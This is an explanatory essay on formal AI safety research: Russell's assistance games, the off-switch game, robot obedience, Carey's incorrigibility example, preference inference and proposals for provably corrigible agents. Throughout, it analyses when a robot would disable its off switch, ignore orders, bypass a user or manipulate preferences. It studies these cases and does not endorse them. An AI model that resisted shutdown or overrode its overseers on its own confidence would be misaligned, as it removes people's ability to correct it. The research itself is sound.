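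In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that six assumptions together imply that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning for the long term in an unknown environment, would kill everyone. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would compete with people for resources and take so much energy that they could no longer grow food. The argument does not cover agents that break one of the assumptions, such as an agent that cares only about a single episode and so does not plan for the long term. The 2022 paper discusses short horizons, quantilizing and risk aversion as possible remedies and raises concerns about each, although Cohen and Hutter had worked on two of them.

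### The true world has to be among the hypotheses

The guarantees for Kosoy's agent, the pessimist and the agent in the sealed room all assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. Evidence can only shift probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with, so if the true world isn't among them, the agent can never assign it any probability.

Suppose a pessimistic agent runs the water heater and considers only two kinds of sensor, one accurate to within 1 degree and one that reads 3 degrees too low. The real sensor works well for a year and then sticks at 70. Neither hypothesis explains the new readings well, but the worst case under either is water at 73 degrees, which is below the cut-off, so the agent leaves the power on while the water boils. More pessimism would not help, because the agent has no model in which a sensor sticks.

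One way to satisfy the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true world is to include every computable world, as AIXI does. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept that their agent would then have to simulate the entire world, alongside many alternatives. A smaller set of hypotheses makes the calculation easier but is less likely to contain the truth.

Taylor's bound does not require realizability, because a quantilizer's beliefs affect only how it ranks actions, and the limit on harm holds for any ranking. The bound does require a safe base distribution, so the quantilizer's designers have to trust the trader instead of the agent's model of the market.

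Later researchers have moved the cautious reasoning out of the agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a separate system that would weigh hypotheses about the world and calculate a bound on the risk of harm. People would then not need to trust the agent to judge its own plans. But if the separate system's hypotheses did not include a stuck sensor, it would approve the heater's plan too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites this work and asks whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer path than building superintelligent agents.

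## Russell's provably beneficial AI and the assistance game, 2016–2019

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argued that advanced AI is dangerous because machines are given fixed objectives. Researchers working on cautious learners tried to limit the harm that a wrong objective could do. Russell instead wanted machines that were unsure of the objective and learned about it from people, and he hoped to prove that people would be better off with such machines. From 2016, he and his colleagues at Berkeley developed this idea as a mathematical game between a person and a robot.

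### The fault in the standard model

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that economics, statistics and control theory follow the same pattern. He considers this model a mistake because, outside artificial settings such as board games, people can rarely state everything they want. In an example from his textbook, a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

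A wrong objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 lecture, Russell gave the example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks. These algorithms can get more clicks by learning what people like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become more predictable. Russell also accepted Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. He gave the example of a robot that disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

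Russell did not favour proven restrictions on behaviour like those in Omohundro's plan. In his 2017 paper *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he compared devising them to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

### The three principles

The 2017 paper proposes three principles for designing machines:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values as fully as possible.
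2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those values are.
3. The machine can learn about them by observing the choices people make.

Russell presented the principles to a wider audience in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he replaced "values" with "preferences", meaning how a person would rank possible futures, including uncertain ones. The third principle now described human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about preferences. Russell counts commands, requests and even inaction as behaviour, so a person can tell the machine what they want.

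Russell (2019) argues in *Provably Beneficial AI* that a machine this uncertain about human preferences can still be useful, and gives the example of a robot asked for coffee. The request is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed. The robot may have no idea how much the person values the vase on the table, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves the vase alone. Leaving things alone is usually a good policy, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

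The principles also change what a reward signal means. In an earlier talk with the same title, from January 2017, Russell argued that the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning defines the agent's goal incorrectly, as maximizing the signal. He saw the signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward. On this view, a robot that took control of the signal, as Ring and Orseau's learner did with its delusion box, would gain nothing and lose the information.

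### What "provably beneficial" was meant to assert

In the January 2017 talk, Russell proposed that researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot. They would then gradually make the formal problem more realistic.

The claim is therefore about a person's expected reward in a mathematical model, with and without a robot that solves the problem. It does not apply to every highly intelligent machine, since one built to solve a different problem might do great harm. Russell wrote in the 2017 paper that researchers could prove such a benefit "in some cases", under assumptions that were "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

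### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), introduced the formal problem. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function by watching somebody act. With this method alone, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself rather than want them to have it. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it leaves no room for explanations, questions or supervised practice.

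The 2016 paper instead makes the person and the robot partners in a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the two players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ
- Θ, the possible reward parameters, each of which describes one thing the human might want
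- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players and depends on the parameter θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and parameter
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards

The game starts with a random draw from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules.

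The robot updates its belief about θ after each human action:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability that a human with this θ would act this way

The last factor is the human model, the assumed link between what people want and what they do.

### From two players to one

Games whose players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Because the only private information in an assistance game is θ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ.

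Suppose the two players are cooking, and the human wants either a sandwich or soup. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action, such as "add meat", and the human a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the human's action.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent cannot see the whole state and assigns probabilities to the hidden part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy that earns the same reward. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering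 how it formed that belief.

The solution assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on their policies before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they thought the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

### Why teaching beats demonstrating

In one small game in the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

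Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who considers only the immediate reward makes two staples, worth $1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5. Its best choice is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92.

If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only $1.00. But the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. The total is $51.00, so the human gives up two cents and gains more than four dollars. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). The expert would make that choice only if θ were exactly 0.5.

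Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two approaches in a larger simulation, in which a robot moved around a grid. The reward at each place depended on either 3 or 10 features, with weights that the robot was not given. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot. The robot then started again from a random place and steered itself, using the rewards it had inferred.

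In the paper's illustrated example, the simulated expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that place was. The simulated teacher gave up some reward to take a more informative path through both areas of high reward, which made the robot's estimate of the rewards much more accurate.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 random sets of weights. They measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the true weights, and measured in two other ways how far its inferences were from the truth. The teacher did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but these statistics don't show how much reward the teaching added.

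The teacher's results also depended on how well the robot expected the human to play. Regret was lowest when it expected good but imperfect play. A robot that expected random movement learned nothing from the path, while one that expected perfect play could not distinguish between the many rewards that would make the same path optimal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to the coffee robot's reason for disabling its switch. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

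Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows the true value of U and always makes the better choice.

| Robot's choice | Result if U = +10 | Result if U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

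The robot gains 4 on average by deferring to the human instead of acting at once, because the human prevents a loss of 20 in one case out of five. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working.

The general proof is short. Whatever U turns out to be, deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the expected value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

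If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting at once is worth 10, and so is deferring, since the human will allow the action. If it is certain that U is −20, switching itself off and deferring are both worth 0. In either case it gains nothing by deferring, so even a small loss from waiting, or any chance of human error, would be a reason not to defer.

The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, a difference of only 0.2. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. In their calculations, the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

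The result also requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 2 and acting at once would be worth 4, so the robot would do better to act. Under utility indifference, the button is more like lightning, and at best the agent has no preference about whether the button works.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another limitation, which is that the human is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. Suppose an inspection report would also reveal whether U is +10 or −20. The robot could disable its switch, read the report, and act only if U is +10. This has an expected value of 8, the same as deferring, so the robot would gain nothing by deferring to the human.

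### Who benefits

In his 2019 slides, Russell presented two theorems with the off-switch game. The first is that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and the second is that the robot is "provably beneficial". The second is easy to check for this game. The human gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and they would get 0 with no robot, so the robot never leaves them worse off, whatever they want.

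Other assistance games may offer weaker protection. If the robot can always do nothing, an optimal pair of policies must earn at least as much on average as the human would alone, but that average is taken over the prior. Suppose the robot has to choose before it can consult anybody, and its prior says that four people in five would gain 10 from an action and the fifth would lose 20. The robot acts, because the expected value is 4, and one person in five is harmed. If the prior is wrong and the action would harm half of all people, the average result is a loss of 5.

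Russell later said that the general result depends on assumptions about the robot's prior, including which preferences it treats as possible. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, from January 2017, he had listed current research topics that included the related problem of how to leave a margin of safety when the robot may be unaware of some things that matter to people, and how to extend the game to several people and several robots.

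### Solving larger games

At first, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games exactly. The coordinator has to consider every rule it might give the human, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. With six possible recipes and a cook who can add one of two ingredients or nothing, the coordinator has to consider 3⁶ = 729 rules at each step.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. Because the human knows θ, the planner can take a candidate plan for the robot and directly calculate the human's best response for each θ. They proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. With two ingredients and three recipes, the solution time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran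 out of memory, while the new one solved problems with up to six recipes in less than half a second.

They used the faster method to compare an assistance game with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in a cooking task with three ingredients. The players always made the right dish in the assistance game, but failed up to half the time with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The difference came from signalling. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. Under the ordinary method, the human may add bread whichever dish they want, which leaves the robot unsure what to make. In the assistance game, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from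 it that the human does not want soup.

Malik and colleagues used an approximate method to solve a version of the assistance game with about ten billion states, but they described their work as far from solving the problem in the real world.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a much larger game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house out of blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. An AI assistant can also place and break blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Both players earn 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

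Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

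Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose one. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go but must be given the scoring rules in advance.

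In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person made 158 changes instead of 200, and together they completed more of the house than the person did alone. In another test, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate people, much as developers train chatbots before using human feedback. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while the other assistant built 3%.

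The researchers also tested the assistants with people, who needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than on their own. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

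These results show that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but the evidence is experimental. The theorems about assistance games concern a robot that has a correct prior and human model and solves the game exactly. AssistanceZero approximates the solution, and it learned its human model partly from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Nobody has proved how much worse its choices might be than the optimal ones, or that a person is always better off with it. Nor has anyone proved Russell's desired theorem for any other system built so far.

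Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the hidden parameter would be a description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another, knowing the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about unclear requests, and less reason to deceive the user, since the reward would come from the judge. But a mistake by the judge would reward the wrong behaviour, so a proof of benefit would also need assumptions about how well the judge understands the task.

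## How the guarantee depends on a correct model of people

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person always makes the better choice. If people make mistakes, the robot's reason to defer depends on how often they make them and on the robot's estimate of that rate.

### A person who sometimes decides wrongly

Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, either allowing a harmful action or blocking a good one. As before, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth:

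0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is worth 4, so the robot does better by deferring only if e is below one third. This limit falls as the robot learns. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting at once is worth 9.7, so it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off switch. They also analysed a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they found that:

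robot's gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A toddler presses the switch at random, so s is zero and the robot can only lose by deferring. An attentive adult has a larger s, and the robot gains by deferring if it is unsure enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

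The robot has to use its own estimate of e, which may be wrong. If people err 5% of the time, deferring is worth 7.4, but a robot that estimates 40% values it at only 3.2, so it acts at once and people get 4 on average. The opposite mistake does less harm in this game. If people err 40% of the time and the robot estimates 5%, it defers and people get 3.2 instead of 4.

### Orders the robot cannot explain

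*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may follow or ignore it. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of what the human wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, which requires a perfectly rational human. As the first robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

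The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot books flights by price and duration alone, and the choices are $200 for 5 hours, $300 for 6 hours and $400 for 7 hours. The human tells it to book the $300 flight because that is the only one that lands in daylight. Whatever weights the robot gives to price and duration, the $300 flight scores halfway between the other two, so it never scores highest. The robot concludes that the human has made a mistake and books a different flight.

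In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still ended up making the best choices. The researchers therefore recommended giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

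They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one if it had seen no others. If it often could not, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

### A sign error in the robot's reward

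*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

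Suppose θ is 1 and the human orders a shutdown. Under the faulty formula, the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so the robot treats the order as a human error and takes the action anyway. If the human gives the best possible orders, a working robot gains 1.5 on average and a faulty one loses 24. The expected result is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05, so the human would be better off without the robot.

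The numbers are illustrative, and the robot would be worth having if the fault rate were below about 6%. Making the robot more uncertain about θ would not help, because the mistake is in the formula that contains θ. A robot that considered a sign error possible could learn from the shutdown order, but its designers would have to foresee each kind of mistake and include it among the robot's hypotheses.

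Carey then supposed that the designers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. This fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that works properly would then shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if the robot gains slightly from it, for example by using the switch for spare parts.

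Carey's general objection is that people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has failed, so the switch should not depend on the robot's prior and reward function being right. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously, in a robot with no reason to remove it even if much of its other code was wrong. This resembles Omohundro's early systems, for which designers could specify reliable shutdown exactly. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

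The same paper describes an error that the test for missing features would not detect. Suppose the human always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as one action, and the robot always carries it out in the worse way. The robot then predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it does the wrong thing forever, and it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

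### Opposite wants behind the same act

These examples assume that the robot knows roughly how people make choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether the robot could learn this from behaviour too. They model a person's actions, which are all an observer sees, as the product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function describes what the person wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases.

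Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. Each row of this table explains the choice:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person chooses | What a robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Takes the better option | Tea |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the worse option | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever it is worth | Either |

Watching the person for longer does not help, because all three rows predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Even an observer who could predict what the person would do in every situation could not tell from those predictions alone which reward function was the true one.

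The same problem affects the off switch. Pressing it means that the action was bad if the person chooses well, but good if the person chooses badly. The robot could estimate e by counting presses only if it already knew what share of its proposals were good. If people press the switch 20% of the time, they may always be right about a robot when 80% of its proposals are good, or always wrong about one when 20% are good.

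When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the explanation in the second row of the table is about as simple as the one in the first. An explanation like the one in the third row is among the simplest possible, because it only has to record what the person does.

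Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without a proof, that the true explanation is considerably more complicated, because it has to contain a precise account of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of the effect for each product and each person. A learner that prefers simple explanations would then favour a wrong one.

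### How much this proves

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. Observation and a preference for simplicity cannot supply these assumptions, so designers must build them in. The result rules out a machine that learns human preferences from behaviour alone, but allows one that also assumes people usually choose what they like better. That assumption is enough to reject the idea that the tea drinker really wants coffee.

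It does not settle cases where people disagree about what the mistake is. A person who says she wants to stop smoking may light a cigarette an hour later. Observers with different views of human nature will disagree about whether the cigarette was a lapse or the statement was insincere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

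Such assumptions are axioms in a proof that a robot benefits people, and they are harder to check than the axioms about the water heater. An engineer can compare the heater's sensor with a second thermometer, but nobody has an independent way to measure what people want, because their answers to questions are also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

Looking inside the decision-maker may help an observer work out what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell from her code whether she had estimated the odds from her cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would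 have to know what the parts of the code represented, and this is harder with a brain.

Even a perfectly rational person's actions may reveal too little about their goal. Suppose a cook who wants a sandwich has to fetch bread first, while one who wants soup is equally likely to fetch bread or tomatoes first. If both dishes were equally likely at the start, seeing the cook fetch bread raises the probability of a sandwich only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. A bias can sometimes reveal more. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an observer can tell from this which reward is larger only if they know that the person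 is an optimist.

### Learning how people make mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that assumed the student cared too much about the short term might infer that he enjoyed writing late at night and delete the draft so he could write it again.

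To get around the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid, who had biases such as being overconfident about avoiding danger or looking only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each simulated person planned, then used it to infer the rewards.

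Learning the biases worked somewhat better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planning program, and this far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact program with a slightly wrong model of the person worked better. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Better networks could change this comparison, but they would still need the added assumptions.

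A robot may also be wrong about which options a person had. If someone buys white bread because the shop has sold out of brown, a robot that assumes both were available will infer a preference for white. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found in simulations that some such mistakes did no harm on average, while others led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

Small errors in a human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a robot assumes that each extra point of value multiplies a person's odds of choosing an option by about 2.7. If the person picks tea over coffee 99 times in 100, the robot infers that tea is worth 4.6 points more. If the person picks tea 999,999 times in a million, it infers a difference of 13.8 points. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the inferred difference in value triples. In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia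 and Dragan proved that small, specially chosen biases in the human model can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model reliably helps.

Other errors can be harmless. Milli and colleagues proved that one common way of estimating preferences leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how random people's choices are. If the robot assumes twice the true amount of randomness, it doubles its estimate of every weight, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. The robot that is optimal when its model is correct may act differently if it makes this error.

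Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate gave more general results in 2022. A robot that assumes people choose better actions more often can still learn which actions are best if that assumption is only partly right, as long as people choose the best actions more often than any others. But under the standard models, a robot that is wrong about how much people discount the future can draw wrong conclusions about what they want. For instance, a robot that overestimates someone's patience may see her take one cake today instead of two tomorrow, and conclude that she likes one cake better than two.

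### Russell's replies

Russell agrees that a machine must not assume people are rational. A machine that assumed this might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose. Russell therefore wants machines to take account of how people think. People also divide their activities into goals and subgoals. For example, writing an introduction is a subgoal of writing an essay. A machine that understood these plans would interpret people's actions better.

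Everybody agrees that chess players normally want to win, so a psychologist can identify their mistakes and study them. Such studies could improve the human model considerably, especially where the goal is equally clear. They help less where the goal is in dispute, as with the smoker.

Another reply is to give the robot a broad prior, so that the person's true preferences are among those it considers. The simulations with extra features support this. But if the robot also has a broad prior over planners, and considers every planner and its reverse equally plausible, each choice is as much evidence for one preference as for the opposite one, and the robot learns nothing. Designers therefore have to allow for many possible preferences while ruling out most of the strange ways people might pursue them. Carey adds that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real robots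 would need shortcuts, which may contain errors of their own.

Learning the human model from data faces the difficulties that Shah and colleagues found. Russell also lists changing preferences as an open problem, since a machine might gradually change people to make them easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann show how an uncertain robot could have this incentive. If it assigns even a small probability to manipulated preferences being people's real ones, it may expect more reward from creating preferences that are very easy to satisfy than from serving the ones people have now.

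### When the robot knows things the person does not

A perfect model of a perfectly rational person is still not enough if the robot and the person have different information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as one of the co-authors, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

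| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user again allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is rational and they share the same goal.

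Giving the user more information can leave her with less control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she knows the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer, with no loss of value, if the user knows everything it knows or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the first example, it would only have to tell her which type of code it had. She could then allow exactly the two good combinations, worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a very capable AI might know far more than it could explain to anyone, and the researchers found cases in which letting the assistant send a few more messages made it defer less. They also assumed that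 there is only one decision and that consulting the user has no drawback.

In these examples the user benefits when the assistant bypasses her. The danger is that a faulty assistant would also bypass her, and she could not tell from its behaviour whether it was faulty.

### Corrigibility without a model of what people want

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University makes deference a separate goal, so it does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about human preferences. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms that reward, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait.

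Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20 points, waiting for approval earns +1, and acting without it earns −1. If the score for waiting or acting is multiplied by a weight of 30, waiting is worth 60 points more than acting, ignoring honesty and side effects. Task results can differ by at most 40 points, so the agent waits no matter how often it thinks the human is wrong. Nayebi proved that for a single decision, an agent with suitable weights meets every corrigibility condition that Soares and colleagues listed except the one about successors, which a single decision does not involve.

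The agent no longer needs a correct model of people to defer, but people still have to make good decisions to benefit. In the off-switch example, deferring is worth 8 − 12e, which is negative if the human errs more than two thirds of the time. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, and proves that people benefit on average only under two further assumptions, that the human always switches the agent off when the available evidence favours doing so and that switching it off at the start does no harm on average.

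Another theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and create copies of themselves. It allows for errors in the learned utility terms and in the agent's planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. The proof requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. The margin that protects against irreversible actions is at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, so it hardly plans ahead. Widening the gaps between the weights does not help, because that also increases M.

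The theorem's limit on failures also grows very quickly with time. If γ is 0.1, a factor in the formula exceeds one billion after ten rounds, so keeping the limit at 1% would require the combined error to be less than a hundred-billionth of the smallest remaining safety margin. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem does not prove that. Its guarantee of benefit over several rounds is even narrower, since it requires the task to go as well as possible in every round and leaves no room for error.

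Engineers also have to learn the five terms from data. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, for example, and describes the remaining work as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting data that covers enough situations. But engineers need evidence that the learned measure of truthfulness stays accurate in situations the data did not cover, including ones where the agent could do better at its task by misleading people.

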